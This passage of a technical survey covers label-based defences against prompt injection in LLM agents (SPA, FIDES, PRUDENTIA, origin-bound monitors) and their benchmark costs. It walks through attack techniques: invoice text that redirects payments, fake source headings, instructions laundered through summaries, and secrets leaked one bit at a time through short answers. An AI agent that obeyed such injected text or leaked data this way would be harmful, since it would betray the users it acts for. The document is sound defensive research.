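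Zou and colleagues acknowledge that soundness now depends on matching items to their sources correctly. An attacker can try to blur the boundaries between sources, for example by ending a web page with a fake heading such as "User's notes" so that the software attributes what follows to the user. Drawing boundaries only between messages would stop that trick, but the software would still have to decide which messages support an item. A session-level label avoids this risk because it doesn't require matching items to sources.

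They accept the risk partly because, in AgentKernel, the operating system restricts the files and network addresses a tool can reach, even if an item is labeled as more trusted than it should be. That could stop a tool from uploading a file to an unknown server. It wouldn't stop a payment to the wrong account, because the payment tool is allowed to contact the bank.

This is a design argument, and how much memory each choice makes unusable depends on what real agents save. The tests of SPA, by Girrens and Wang, partly answer this question. SPA labels each stored value, so the tests show the drawbacks of item-level labels, but they don't compare them with session-level labels.

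### How SPA stores and reuses a value

SPA handles each user request as follows.

1. The software gives the planner the request, the user's earlier requests, the list of tools and a description of each stored value.
2. The planner writes one complete plan. A plan can contain six kinds of step: retrieve a stored value, call a tool, ask the quarantined model, show something to the user, branch, or loop.
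3. The software checks that the plan is well formed.
4. It works out the label of every value the plan will produce, including the effect of branches and loops, and rejects the plan if a tool call would break the tool's policy.
5. An interpreter runs the plan exactly as checked.
6. The software stores each value that a tool or the quarantined model produced.

If any step fails, the request ends there.

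In step 6, the software splits each value into three parts.

| Part | What it holds | What uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The data itself | The interpreter, tools and quarantined model |
| Label | Its integrity and confidentiality | The label check |
| Description | The names and types of its fields, the purpose of the step, what the result means, and the request it came from | The planner |

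The description lets the planner recognise a useful value without reading it. The planner writes the purpose and meaning in the plan, before the tool returns anything, so an outsider whose text ends up in the content can't add words to the description. An outsider can still prevent a description from existing by making a step fail, because the software then doesn't store that step's result.

To use a stored value, the plan must contain an explicit retrieve step. The check then restores the saved label:

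label of the retrieved value = saved label ⊔ pc,

where pc is the label of the current branch. A tool's result gets the label of its step joined with the tool's own output label, which covers what the tool brings in. A web search that the user words carefully still returns strangers' text, so its output label is U. A summary by the quarantined model inherits the label of what it summarised, which closes the route in Louck's backup example.

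### The invoice on Monday and Tuesday

On Monday, the user asks SPA to fetch Acme's invoice and keep the details. The planner writes a plan that calls the invoice tool and has the quarantined model extract the account number and amount. The invoice tool returns text written by outsiders, so the software labels the invoice and the extracted details (U, H). It stores them with a description such as "payment details from Acme's invoice, with fields for account and amount". The hidden instruction about bank statements stays in the content. If the quarantined model reads the instruction, it can't act on it because it has no tools.

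On Tuesday, the user writes, "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". The planner sees Monday's request and the description, and writes a plan like this:

```
details = retrieve("Acme payment details")
send_money(account=details.account, amount=details.amount)
```

The plan matches what the user wanted, and the instruction never reached the planner. The check restores the label (U, H) to `details`. If the payment tool requires trusted input, the software rejects the plan before any step runs.

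Acme doesn't get paid either, even if the invoice is genuine. FIDES could pair an account from a trusted payee list with the invoice's amount, but SPA has only one limit for the whole tool, so the untrusted amount blocks the payment. The user would have to type the amount, since values in the user's own request count as trusted. The plan would then pass if the account came from a trusted list.

The labels are also coarse, because SPA retrieves and labels each stored value as a whole. Girrens and Wang suggest finer labels and requirements as future work.

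### AgentDojo-MQ

AgentDojo's resets clear stored data, so Girrens and Wang converted its 97 user tasks into AgentDojo-MQ, making each task an episode of two to five requests. For each task, they drew by hand a graph of the results it depends on, used a program to divide the graph into turns, and had GPT-5.4 write each turn's request as a user might word it. In one episode, the user asks about a networking event in the calendar and then asks for the invitees' email addresses. Tools, stored values and any planted text persist throughout each episode, and scoring happens at the end.

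The evaluation included 97 tasks without attacks and 949 attacks in each configuration, with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, as both planner and quarantined model. An ordinary SPA planner sees the installed tools, while an abstract one plans without seeing them, as in ACE.

| Requests per task | Planner | Label checks | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
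| One | Ordinary | Off | 53.0% | 54.7% | 0.4% |
| One | Ordinary | On | 29.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| One | Abstract | Off | 14.1% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| One | Abstract | On | 6.7% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| Several | Ordinary, with stored content visible | Off | 65.9% | 66.8% | 0.6% |
| Several | Ordinary | Off | 62.5% | 60.0% | 0.3% |
| Several | Ordinary | On | 35.3% | 33.7% | 0.2% |
| Several | Abstract | Off | 12.6% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
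| Several | Abstract | On | 9.7% | 8.3% | 0.0% |

With the ordinary planner, label checks reduce utility by 24 percentage points on single requests and 27 on episodes. These losses are 45% and 44% of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete, so carrying labels across requests adds little to the loss in this test. Most of the loss comes from refusing untrusted arguments, which also happens within single requests, where the checks rejected about 53% of plans.

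These averages weight each setting by its number of attacks, so the workspace setting accounts for 59% of the weight. Counting every user task equally gives similar results, with utility falling from 52.6% to 27.8% on single requests and from 60.8% to 33.0% on episodes. The loss on single requests ranged from 6 points in banking to 35 in travel.

Hiding the stored content from the planner reduced utility much less. Letting the planner read it raised utility on episodes by 3.4 points, although the effect ranged from a gain of 25 points in banking to a loss of 20 in travel, which has only 20 tasks. The planner could also usually find old results from their descriptions. When a later request depended on a stored value, it retrieved a value from the right earlier turn 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. Including cases where the earlier turn had stored nothing, the figures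 were 80.1% and 73.4%.

The security results are harder to interpret, because so few attacks succeeded even without labels. Most injected instructions have no effect on a planner that writes its plan before seeing any results. On single requests without label checks, four of the 949 attacks succeeded, all on the same banking task. Attackers' text passed through the quarantined model into the arguments of trusted tools, causing three unauthorised transfers and a password change. A fixed plan can't stop attacks of this kind, but the label checks blocked all four. The 0.2% attack success rate in the multi-request tests with label checks comes from two runs in the travel setting. The software had rejected the plan in both, but AgentDojo still counted the attacks as successful.

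Girrens and Wang call the attack a weak test of delayed injection. It is an instruction to carry out the attacker's task, and it wasn't designed to be stored in memory and take effect later. Only 0.6% of attacks succeeded even when later planners could read the stored content. MemHarmBench's planted rules succeeded far more often against other agents because they were written as standing rules for future tasks. SPA's low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against an attacker who targets its memory. Its design is stronger evidence, because it keeps stored content away from the planner and restores the content's label before any tool can use it.

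### A monitor that binds memory to its origin

SPA's protection requires an agent built around complete plans. Louck designed a monitor for ordinary agents, which read their memories and choose tools one at a time. When the agent saves an item, the monitor records its origin from the channel it arrived through, such as the user's authenticated messages, an approved tool or a web page. The item's text does not affect this record. The monitor also treats anything derived from an untrusted item as untrusted, including the agent's own notes and the output of a trusted tool that received untrusted input.

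Before a consequential action, the monitor looks at the value that matters most, such as the payee. If that value comes from an untrusted item, the monitor allows the action only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact action. In the invoice case, the monitor would block the attacker's account number but allow Acme's real one if, say, the company's supplier register and the bank both confirmed it.

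Louck tested the monitor with eight models in a loop where the agent looks something up in notes or on the web, then makes a payment or sends something. The agent acted on the attacker's value in 61.7% of 128 episodes without a defence, and never with the monitor. Louck also ran the monitor on Mem0, a memory system that rewrites and merges facts as it stores them. Attacks succeeded in 50.0% of 96 episodes without the monitor and in none with it. The labels survived the rewriting because the monitor kept them in its own record.

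Louck tested whether a filter could do as well by having a language model score each memory item from 0 to 100 for signs of malice and varying the score at which the software blocked an item. All the attacks in this test had been laundered in one of the three ways.

| Score needed to block | Legitimate actions allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 85.2% | 18.5% |
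| 50 | 88.9% | 22.2% |
| 75 | 100% | 25.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 55.6% |
| Origin-bound monitor | 100% | 0% |

No threshold stopped every attack while allowing every legitimate action. The test was small, with 81 attacks and 27 legitimate actions, but the reason applies beyond it. A laundered instruction and a genuine reminder can read alike, so a score based on the text can't separate them.

Links from notes to their sources did better than the filter against some attacks, but they need a default for notes whose link is missing. Trusting such notes let 78% of attacks through the agent's own summaries succeed. Distrusting them stopped all of these attacks but also blocked every legitimate action whose source was unclear. Under either default, 74% of attacks through a trusted tool succeeded, because the link to the tool was real.

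The monitor got its perfect scores in tests that gave it correct origin labels, and with correct labels the rule can hardly fail. In practice, somebody has to decide which tools count as trusted, and Louck's guarantees hold only if those decisions are right. The 100% score for legitimate actions also covers only those that two trusted sources had confirmed. Without confirmation, the monitor would have asked the user every time. In another test, removing the confirmation route left attack success at zero but reduced utility from 96% to 77%.

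Confirmation from multiple sources helps only to the extent that the sources are independent. Louck simulated an attacker who controlled two sources that shared an upstream provider. A monitor that only counted sources let 67% of these attacks through, while one that treated sources with a shared provider as a single source blocked them all. When the attacker controlled two independent sources, 67% of attacks succeeded against either monitor, and only requiring three confirmations stopped them.

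The monitor must also identify which memory item supplied a value, which can be difficult when a model has read several. An agent might infer an account number from fragments in different notes, and Louck acknowledges that the monitor could miss this. SPA avoids this problem by requiring its plan to name every stored value that a call uses, but it needs a planner that can write the plan without seeing the data.

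## Making untrusted data usable again: limited answers, endorsement and human approval

Sound tracking never turns untrusted data into trusted data, but people use agents largely to act on outside information, such as bills, customers' emails and bug reports. If labels can only change from trusted to untrusted, the agent will eventually have to refuse this work, so every sound design needs a controlled way to relax a label.

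### Endorsement and declassification

Endorsement lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a stated purpose, so its label changes from U to T. Declassification, the counterpart for secrets, releases selected data to people whom its label excludes, so the label changes from H to L or the set of readers grows. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes both as controlled exceptions and calls authorising them securely a longstanding challenge.

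Neither operation changes the data itself. In Garby and colleagues' programming language, endorsing a secret password makes it trusted but leaves it secret. Endorsement also has no effect inside a branch that the program takes because of untrusted data. Otherwise, a stranger's email could make the program endorse the stranger's own text.

Microsoft gives an example that calls for declassification. Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures, and another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet. A reply that draws on both emails has the readers

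{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own. Microsoft's sample policy for a messaging tool allows a message if the agent decided to send it in a trusted context, or if everyone in the channel may already read the content. Otherwise it asks the user and names the people who would gain access. In this case the software would ask Alex, although the figures are arguably Priya's to release. A list of readers doesn't record who may add to it.

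Release rules are laborious to write because each task needs its own. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, avoids them by comparing the agent with an imaginary copy that runs the same plan but never obeys injected text, and counts as a leak only what the injection adds. If a user lets an assistant send their calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, an injected request for the calendar gives the attacker nothing new, but an injected request for a password-reset code does. The test accepts whatever the task discloses, so it doesn't detect when a user shares too much.

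### Who may raise trust, and for what scope

The endorser must be a person or ordinary code following a rule written in advance, because an attacker may be steering the agent's own model. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, cites earlier work that classifies releases by what is released, who may release it, where and when. The same questions apply to endorsement, and a broader endorsement gives an attacker more to exploit.

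| Scope of the permission | Example | What an attacker could still choose |
|---|---|---|
| One value in one field | A file path from an error log | Another path that passes the check |
| One exact call | A payment of a stated amount to a stated account | Nothing in the call, though the attacker may have supplied the details the user approved |
| The next call to a tool | The next email | The recipient and the text |
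| One document for the rest of the session | An emailed to-do list | Any instruction in the document |
| A tool until further notice | "Always allow" | Any call to that tool, at any time |

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system with the narrowest of these scopes. Suppose a coding agent reads the log of a failed test. The model can suggest which file to repair, but its suggestion stays untrusted until trusted code has checked the path and issued a release for the path field alone. The system doesn't let the log's contents determine which tool is used or fill in the field that records a person's approval. The agent may quote the log in a comment, but the quotation becomes untrusted input again if another agent reads it. In 400 test episodes with coding agents, the system completed 231 tasks safely and let no unauthorised value, effect or call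 through.

Dongol gives computer-checked proofs about the second and third rows. In one example, Alice approves an email reply, but her approval permits the next email whatever it contains. Before the agent sends the reply, an injected instruction makes the agent email her private data to the attacker. The software allows that email because her approval is still unused, then blocks the reply she approved because the approval has been used up.

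If the approval covers only the exact reply that Alice saw, the software blocks the injected email. A very small leak remains when the private data happens to be identical to the reply. The message then goes out one step early, and an attacker who can measure when it is sent learns that the two match.

### Answers too short to hold an instruction

Trusted code can endorse a value automatically if the value's form leaves little room for an attack. FIDES does this by restricting what the quarantined model may return. The planner limits the answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a list. The software enforces that format with constrained decoding, which blocks any token that doesn't fit, so the model can't return a sentence even if it has been hijacked.

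Costa and colleagues add the type of the answer to its label. They order types by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string.

A yes or no answer (bool) drawn from public, untrusted text gets the label ((U, L), bool). A policy can accept this label in a consequential action but refuse ((U, L), string), the label for free text from the same source, because a stranger can influence a yes or no by at most one bit. The planner can also give the reader a fixed list of possible jobs (an enum), such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email, and act on the choice. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need it, so their results don't measure how well it works.

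In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built three agents on a similar principle. The reader may send the planner numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list, but no free text.

- The shopping agent's reader turns each customer review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The planner sees the median scores and the number of reviews.
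- The calendar agent's reader turns an email thread into a list of time slots. The meeting's description stays in a variable.
- The bug-fixing agent's reader turns a bug report into a category, file numbers and line numbers. Software converts the file numbers into paths.

The last agent shows how much an agent can do with such answers. A planner that has never seen the report uses the locations to write three possible repair plans. A judge that has seen the report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one. No injected instruction succeeded against any of the three agents.

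### The sum of many short answers

A choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits. Over a session with n answers, the limit is

log₂ k₁ + log₂ k₂ + … + log₂ kₙ.

Suppose the planner receives 200 yes-or-no answers during a long session. Each carries at most 1 bit, so together they can carry up to 200 bits, or 25 eight-bit characters. That is enough for a British international bank account number, which has 22 characters.

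Joining bool with bool still gives bool, so the labels don't show this total, and a limit on each value doesn't limit the total for the session.

This matters more for secrets than for injected instructions. To smuggle in an instruction, an attacker would have to control many answers and get the planner to read them as a coded message, which is unlikely if the planner wrote the questions. Jacob and colleagues rule out the easiest version of this attack by capping the length of lists. Stealing a secret is easier because the attacker can decode the answers himself. If the reader can see a password, each of the attacker's emails could tell the reader to answer according to a different bit of it. If the answers affect anything public, such as whether the agent replies, the attacker can collect the bits one by one.

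Whole numbers need particular care because an integer of unlimited size can encode any text, including instructions. The shopping agent's scores avoid this problem by ranging only from 0 to 10, so each score has 11 possible values and carries about 3.5 bits.

The software could keep a budget for the session, adding log₂ k bits for every answer chosen from k options that reaches the planner, and ask a person once the total passes a limit. A budget of 40 bits would allow 40 yes-or-no answers or 20 choices from four options. The software has to keep the count across context resets. A long-running agent that sorts customers' emails would use up 40 bits in a morning. A separate budget for each sender would interfere less with legitimate work, though an attacker can get around it by sending from many addresses.

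No budget helps when a single bit decides something important. Suppose the user says, "Pay Acme's invoice once they confirm delivery." The planner queries the reader about whether Acme has confirmed, and one false "yes" releases the full payment. Jacob and colleagues exclude such misleading answers from the attacks they defend against. Their use of medians helps a little, since one fake review hardly changes the median score, but someone who writes most of the reviews can set it.

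The policy should therefore depend on what an answer is used to decide, as well as on its size. Before making this payment, the agent should check the company's own warehouse records for the delivery, or ask the user.

### What a person approves

When a policy blocks a call, the software can ask the user for permission. The user's approval acts as an endorsement, but it is a good one only if the user can tell what they are approving.

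Users often can't properly review what an agent asks them to approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of questions per session. In 31, the question was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on one line.

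Labels can improve the approval question by letting the software show which argument came from a stranger and who would receive the data, facts an attacker can't rewrite. For the fraudulent invoice, rather than just asking "Allow `send_money`?", the software could show the account number, state that it came from the supplier's document, and point out that it differs from the one in the user's list of payees.

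The approval screen could also show the combined effect of the agent's earlier actions. The chains of calls in *STAC* and the ten payments of $90 both look harmless when each call is reviewed separately. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and their cumulative consequences.

Better screens don't remove approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after seeing too many. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that the main alternative in commercial agents is a language model that approves actions automatically, often giving the user little control. Some tools ask less often by remembering earlier answers. GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex, for instance, let users grant permission once, or for a session or longer. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of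 software practitioners, warns that repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so a tool shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

An "always allow" permission can also remain in force after the conditions that justified it have changed. Suppose a user who is collecting printer quotes lets the agent email suppliers without asking. The context contains nothing secret then, so the permission is reasonable. A month later, the agent has the department's budget open when it reads a supplier's reply, and an instruction hidden in the reply can make it send the figures without asking the user.

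*Agent libOS* avoids this by making each release valid once, for one exact message, recipient and version of the source data. That is safe, but the user again has to answer frequent questions. A compromise would be to cancel a standing permission when the context's label becomes more restrictive than it was when the user agreed. In the printer example, the permission would end when the agent opened the budget.

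### PRUDENTIA

A FIDES planner doesn't know the policies, so it may open a stranger's email unnecessarily and then be unable to make a payment. In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues at Microsoft presented PRUDENTIA, an agent that runs on top of FIDES. To reduce the number of requests for human approval, it gives the planner a reason to avoid them.

1. Each tool's description includes its policy, and the planner can see the label on its own context.
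2. Before opening a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it will make afterwards.
3. When it opens a variable, the planner can ask the user to endorse the contents. If the user agrees, the context stays trusted.

Suppose a harmless email contains ten jobs, each of which needs a consequential call. Without endorsement, the agent would lose its trusted label when it opened the email and have to ask for approval ten times. PRUDENTIA can ask once, to endorse the email. If it needs the email only to answer a question, it can open the email without asking, because no consequential call will follow.

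However, endorsing the email is a larger decision than approving one call. The user has to read all of it, and any instruction they overlook becomes trusted along with the ten jobs. Kolluri and colleagues offer no equivalent of endorsement for secrets, because whether to release private information depends heavily on the situation. For private information, the agent asks the user about individual calls instead.

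The planner decides only what to request. The label checks are unchanged, so a bad plan leads to more questions or a failed task but can't bypass a policy.

### Counting interruptions

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to label-based defences. It compares the tasks a defended agent completes on its own with those an undefended agent completes without restrictions, but a careful user of the undefended agent would have to approve every consequential action. The researchers therefore count how often each agent needs a person ("human in the loop", or HITL).

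Let vᵢ be the number of interventions that task i needs. The two measures are:

- HITL load, the sum of vᵢ over all the tasks that the agent completes;
- TCR@k, the share of all tasks that it completes with vᵢ ≤ k.

TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 covers tasks that the agent completes entirely on its own, and TCR@∞ allows any number of interventions.

They compared PRUDENTIA with three other agents on AgentDojo. The first has no labels and asks for approval before every consequential call. The second makes the same calls but keeps one label for its context and asks for approval only when a call breaks a policy. The third is FIDES. Each cell gives the HITL load, then TCR@0, averaged over five runs.

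| Model | No labels | One context label | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 / 28.0% | 39.4 / 38.4% | 7.8 / 50.3% | 23.8 / 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 48.2 / 24.3% | 32.4 / 35.5% | 18.8 / 50.1% | 16.4 / 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 48.6 / 32.8% | 34.6 / 42.5% | 36.8 / 53.2% | 19.2 / 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 / 35.1% | 40.4 / 43.4% | 41.3 / 57.1% | 7.3 / 72.7% |

Even a single context label removes between a fifth and a third of the interruptions without reducing the number of completed tasks. Coarse labels look better here than in their utility figures because the system asks a person about a blocked call instead of letting it fail.

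PRUDENTIA's advantage over FIDES depends on the model. With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA needed less than a fifth as many interventions and, when interventions were unlimited, completed 80.0% of tasks, compared with 78.9% for FIDES. With GPT-4o, the only one of the four models that isn't a reasoning model, FIDES needed fewer interventions and completed more tasks on its own. Planning around policies seems to require a capable model, and today's models are considerably stronger than GPT-5. PRUDENTIA also costs more than FIDES, about two to two and a half times as much per task with GPT-4o.

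HITL load leaves out failed tasks, so an agent can lower it by failing more often. Kolluri and colleagues observed that in most failed runs the agent kept attempting calls that broke a policy. A real user would have had to answer requests about at least some of those calls. The measure also counts every intervention equally, although endorsing a long email takes more care than approving one payment. And it assumes that the person always decides correctly, so it doesn't measure how well people answer.

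The second benchmark, WASP, tests agents that use a web browser. The agent posts a comment or upvotes something on simulated Reddit and GitLab sites, where posts and issues contain planted instructions. PRUDENTIA hides user-written text and shows the planner only the site's own buttons and fields.

| Measure, across four models and two sites | No labels | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that diverted the agent | 14.6% to 61.1% | 0% |
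| Average interventions per task | 1.00 to 3.65 | 0 |
| Tasks completed with unlimited interventions | 25.0% to 72.9% | 50.0% to 85.4% |

On WASP, PRUDENTIA completed at least as many tasks in every configuration, partly because the planted text no longer confused the planner. But the agent can comment or upvote without knowing what a post contains, so it never has to open a variable. Kolluri and colleagues report that FIDES does about as well, while an agent with one context label has to ask for approval of every consequential call. The WASP results therefore support hiding untrusted text, but the benchmark is a poor test of planning around policies.

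Even when an agent needs to ask the user fewer security questions, it has other reasons to ask for approval. A planner that has read only trusted data can still misunderstand the user and pay the wrong bill, and trust labels won't reveal the mistake.

### Signed documents

A digital signature might let software endorse a document without asking anyone. It shows that the holder of a particular key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since. If Acme signed its invoices, the agent could detect a changed account number, which would stop the fraud in the running example.

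*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation, or a code change from an authenticated maintainer, might justify a less restrictive label. It adds that authentication establishes origin but not safety or correctness, so a policy must still authorise the exception. Acme's signature proves little if an attacker has broken into its billing system. The signature also covers any text Acme copied from others, including an instruction hidden in a customer's comment.

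A narrow endorsement limits these risks. A company's policy could accept the account number and amount from invoices that Acme has signed, up to a fixed sum, and leave the rest of the text untrusted. Labels that list possible writers suit this approach because the invoice's integrity label could be {Acme} instead of U. The payment tool could then accept Acme as a writer for payments to Acme but not for changes to the user's password.

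Costa and colleagues mention that a document could also be endorsed, or marked as trusted, after a prompt injection classifier approves it. They warn that relying on such detectors can dilute the guarantees. A classifier's approval is much weaker evidence than a signature, because an attacker can't forge a signature by trying different wordings.

An invoice's signature also stays valid when someone sends the invoice again. An agent that accepts signed invoices therefore needs to keep a record, across sessions, of the ones it has paid.

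## What each choice costs on agent security benchmarks

A defence that checks labels blocks some safe work, and endorsement recovers only part of it. Costa and colleagues measured this loss most clearly, because they compared three planners under the same labels and policies. Their 2025 results use GPT-4o and o1, which are now far behind the best models. A later study repeated much of the comparison with newer models, and finer labels still beat a single label.

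### The FIDES experiment

The three planners were FIDES, the basic planner with one context label, and a variable-passing planner, which hides the same untrusted data as FIDES but can never inspect it.

Costa and colleagues ran each planner on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with and without policy checks, and averaged five runs. They used GPT-4o for both planning and quarantined reading in the main tests, and repeated the utility tests with o1. They used GPT-4o and the workspace tasks to tune the instructions for handling variables, then reused those instructions everywhere else. When a policy blocked a call, the planner got an error message and could try something different.

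The security tests used the "tool knowledge" attack and GPT-4o. They also included the tool filter, which removes unneeded tools before the agent starts.

| Planner | Policy checks | Successful attacks, AgentDojo's count | After manual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 160 | 152 |
| Tool filter | Off | 25 | 20 |
| Variable-passing | Off | 12 | 0 |
| FIDES | Off | 23 | 21 |
| Basic | On | 18 | 0 |
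| Variable-passing | On | 14 | 0 |
| FIDES | On | 3 | 0 |

(The paper gives a total of 20 for the basic planner with checks, but its four settings add up to 18.)

Hiding data prevented most attacks even without policies. Twenty-one attacks still got past FIDES because the model could open a variable and then call any tool. With policy checks on, no attacks succeeded against any of the three planners, so the choice between them depends on how many tasks they complete.

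The next table gives the percentage of user tasks completed when nobody attacks, with GPT-4o first and o1 second. The last column is the unweighted average across the four settings.

| Planner | Policy checks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 75.0 / 70.0 | 70.0 / 82.0 | 98.8 / 96.2 | 93.3 / 87.6 | 84.3 / 84.0 |
| Basic | On | 37.0 / 48.0 | 73.0 / 75.0 | 37.5 / 37.5 | 20.0 / 17.1 | 41.9 / 44.4 |
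| Variable-passing | Off | 47.5 / 24.5 | 43.0 / 2.0 | 57.4 / 28.8 | 38.1 / 17.2 | 46.5 / 18.1 |
| Variable-passing | On | 48.0 / 26.0 | 44.0 / 4.0 | 56.3 / 33.8 | 35.2 / 17.1 | 45.9 / 20.2 |
| FIDES | Off | 63.5 / 77.5 | 50.0 / 75.0 | 65.0 / 78.8 | 63.8 / 79.0 | 60.6 / 77.6 |
| FIDES | On | 59.0 / 64.5 | 41.0 / 68.0 | 52.5 / 56.2 | 47.6 / 54.3 | 50.0 / 60.8 |

Workspace has 40 tasks and banking only 16, but counting every task equally moves these averages by less than four points.

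Attacks narrow the gap between the undefended basic planner and FIDES with policy checks. With GPT-4o, the basic planner's average fell from 84% to 72% under attack because injected instructions diverted it from the user's task, while the FIDES average stayed at 50%.

### Design cost and policy cost

A FIDES agent can fail a task in two ways. The model may not manage to work with variables, which results from the design and happens even with the policies switched off. Or the model may propose the right call and a policy may block it.

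The basic planner needs no extra design work, because it is an ordinary agent with a label attached. Adding policies alone cut its score from 84% to 42% with GPT-4o. The score fell sharply on banking tasks because many of them depend on instructions in files. In the Slack setting, even channel names count as untrusted, so listing the channels taints the agent's context.

FIDES with GPT-4o lost 24 points because of its design and another 11 because of policies. Costa and colleagues examined the failures and found that GPT-4o could write correct queries for the quarantined model but didn't do so consistently, and that it mixed up variable names. With o1, the loss from the design fell to 6 points.

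The paper's introduction puts the performance loss from hiding and revealing information at "only 6.3 %" without naming a model, and a later passage puts it at 23.7%. The first figure is for o1 and the second for GPT-4o, so they don't contradict each other. Both are differences in percentage points measured with the policies switched off, so neither includes the tasks that policies block.

With FIDES, the loss in task completion from enforcing policies rose instead, from 11 points with GPT-4o to 17 with o1. This is probably because o1 got further with tasks that depend on untrusted data, which are the ones policies stop. GPT-4o had often failed before a policy could stop it.

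Kolluri and colleagues reran the basic planner and FIDES on AgentDojo under the same policies. They report what each agent achieves with unlimited human approvals, when nothing stays blocked, and with no approvals, when every action the policies block stays blocked. The difference between these figures gives the same split for four models. All costs below are in percentage points.

| Model | Study | FIDES, design cost | FIDES, policy cost | One context label, policy cost |
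|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Costa and colleagues | 24 | 11 | 42 |
| o1 | Costa and colleagues | 6 | 17 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | Kolluri and colleagues | 16 | 6 | 34 |
| o3-mini | Kolluri and colleagues | −2 | 14 | 27 |
| o4-mini | Kolluri and colleagues | −6 | 23 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | Kolluri and colleagues | −7 | 22 | 29 |

A negative design cost means that FIDES completed more tasks than the basic planner. With GPT-5, FIDES completed 78.9% of tasks and the basic planner 72.3%, so variables were no longer a difficulty, but the policy cost remained. Overall, FIDES was 15 points below an unrestricted basic planner, and the single context label was 29 points below it.

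Some of the performance loss from enforcing policies is avoidable. PRUDENTIA, which has a policy-aware planner, lost only 7 points with GPT-5 when policies were enforced. FIDES must therefore have lost many tasks because its planner opened variables it could have left closed.

### Travel, and the limits of a better model

With GPT-4o, travel is the only setting where policy checks didn't reduce the share of tasks the basic planner completed. It completed 73% with checks and 70% without, a difference well within the variation between runs. Many travel tasks use tools that the policies allow in an untrusted context as long as no private data reaches the wrong person, which never happens in this setting. Hiding the data therefore makes the tasks harder without any benefit, which is why FIDES completed only 41%. With o1, FIDES completed 68% and the basic planner 75%. One label for the context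 is the better choice when policies are this permissive.

The travel results also show how often the benchmark gives credit for guesses. Costa and colleagues classify all 20 travel tasks as impossible to solve by passing variables without reading them, yet the variable-passing planner with GPT-4o scored 43%. For example, it recommended the right hotel without seeing any ratings. In one banking task, it got credit for doing nothing when it lacked the details of a bill. With o1, the planner scored 2% on travel. Its o1 scores of 2% to 29% contradict Costa and colleagues' statement that it performs well with that model. It may have scored low because o1 followed their instruction to stop if it needed to see hidden data.

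The share of tasks that are data-independent is a rough ceiling on what a better model could achieve with FIDES, which can in principle complete all of them under these policies. That share is 56% in banking, 57% in Slack, 90% in travel and 95% in workspace. With o1, FIDES had already reached 56% in banking and 54% in Slack. A stronger model could still do much better in travel and workspace, but in banking and Slack most further gains would have to come from different policies, limited answers or a person's endorsement.

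### Results from other studies

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, ran the released code of CaMeL and Progent on all of AgentDojo. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 user tasks. Progent let 24 attacks through and completed 59 tasks, the same number as SecureClaw.

The following table sets these results beside the others. Unless it says otherwise, the figures are for AgentDojo with no attack in progress.

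| Defence | Measured by | Model or set-up | Utility without it | Utility with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One context label | Costa and colleagues | GPT-4o | 84% | 42% |
| One context label | Kolluri and colleagues | GPT-5 | 72% | 43% |
| Progent | Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, part of the benchmark, under attack | 45% | 27% |
| Progent | *SecureClaw* | Released code, adapted | – | 61% |
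| FIDES | Costa and colleagues | GPT-4o | 84% | 50% |
| FIDES | Costa and colleagues | o1 | 84% | 61% |
| FIDES | Kolluri and colleagues | GPT-5 | 72% | 57% |
| CaMeL | Its designers, cited by Narisetty and colleagues | o3, listed as under attack | 84% | 77% |
| CaMeL | Nikolaou and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 51% |
| CaMeL | *SecureClaw* | Released code, adapted | – | 30% |
| SPA | Girrens and Wang | GPT-5.4 nano | 53% | 29% |
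| RTBAS | Zhong and colleagues | GPT-4o | – | 7% to 10% lower |

The safest comparisons are between rows from the same study, which share a model, a set of labels and a way of counting. The two Microsoft studies are also comparable with each other, because Kolluri and colleagues built on the FIDES code and kept its policies. Small differences between other studies mean little, because GPT-4o's scores without any defence vary by more than many of the gaps between defences. It completed 82% of tasks for Costa and colleagues (counting each task equally), 72% for Kolluri and colleagues, and 67% in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), which used 76 of the tasks.

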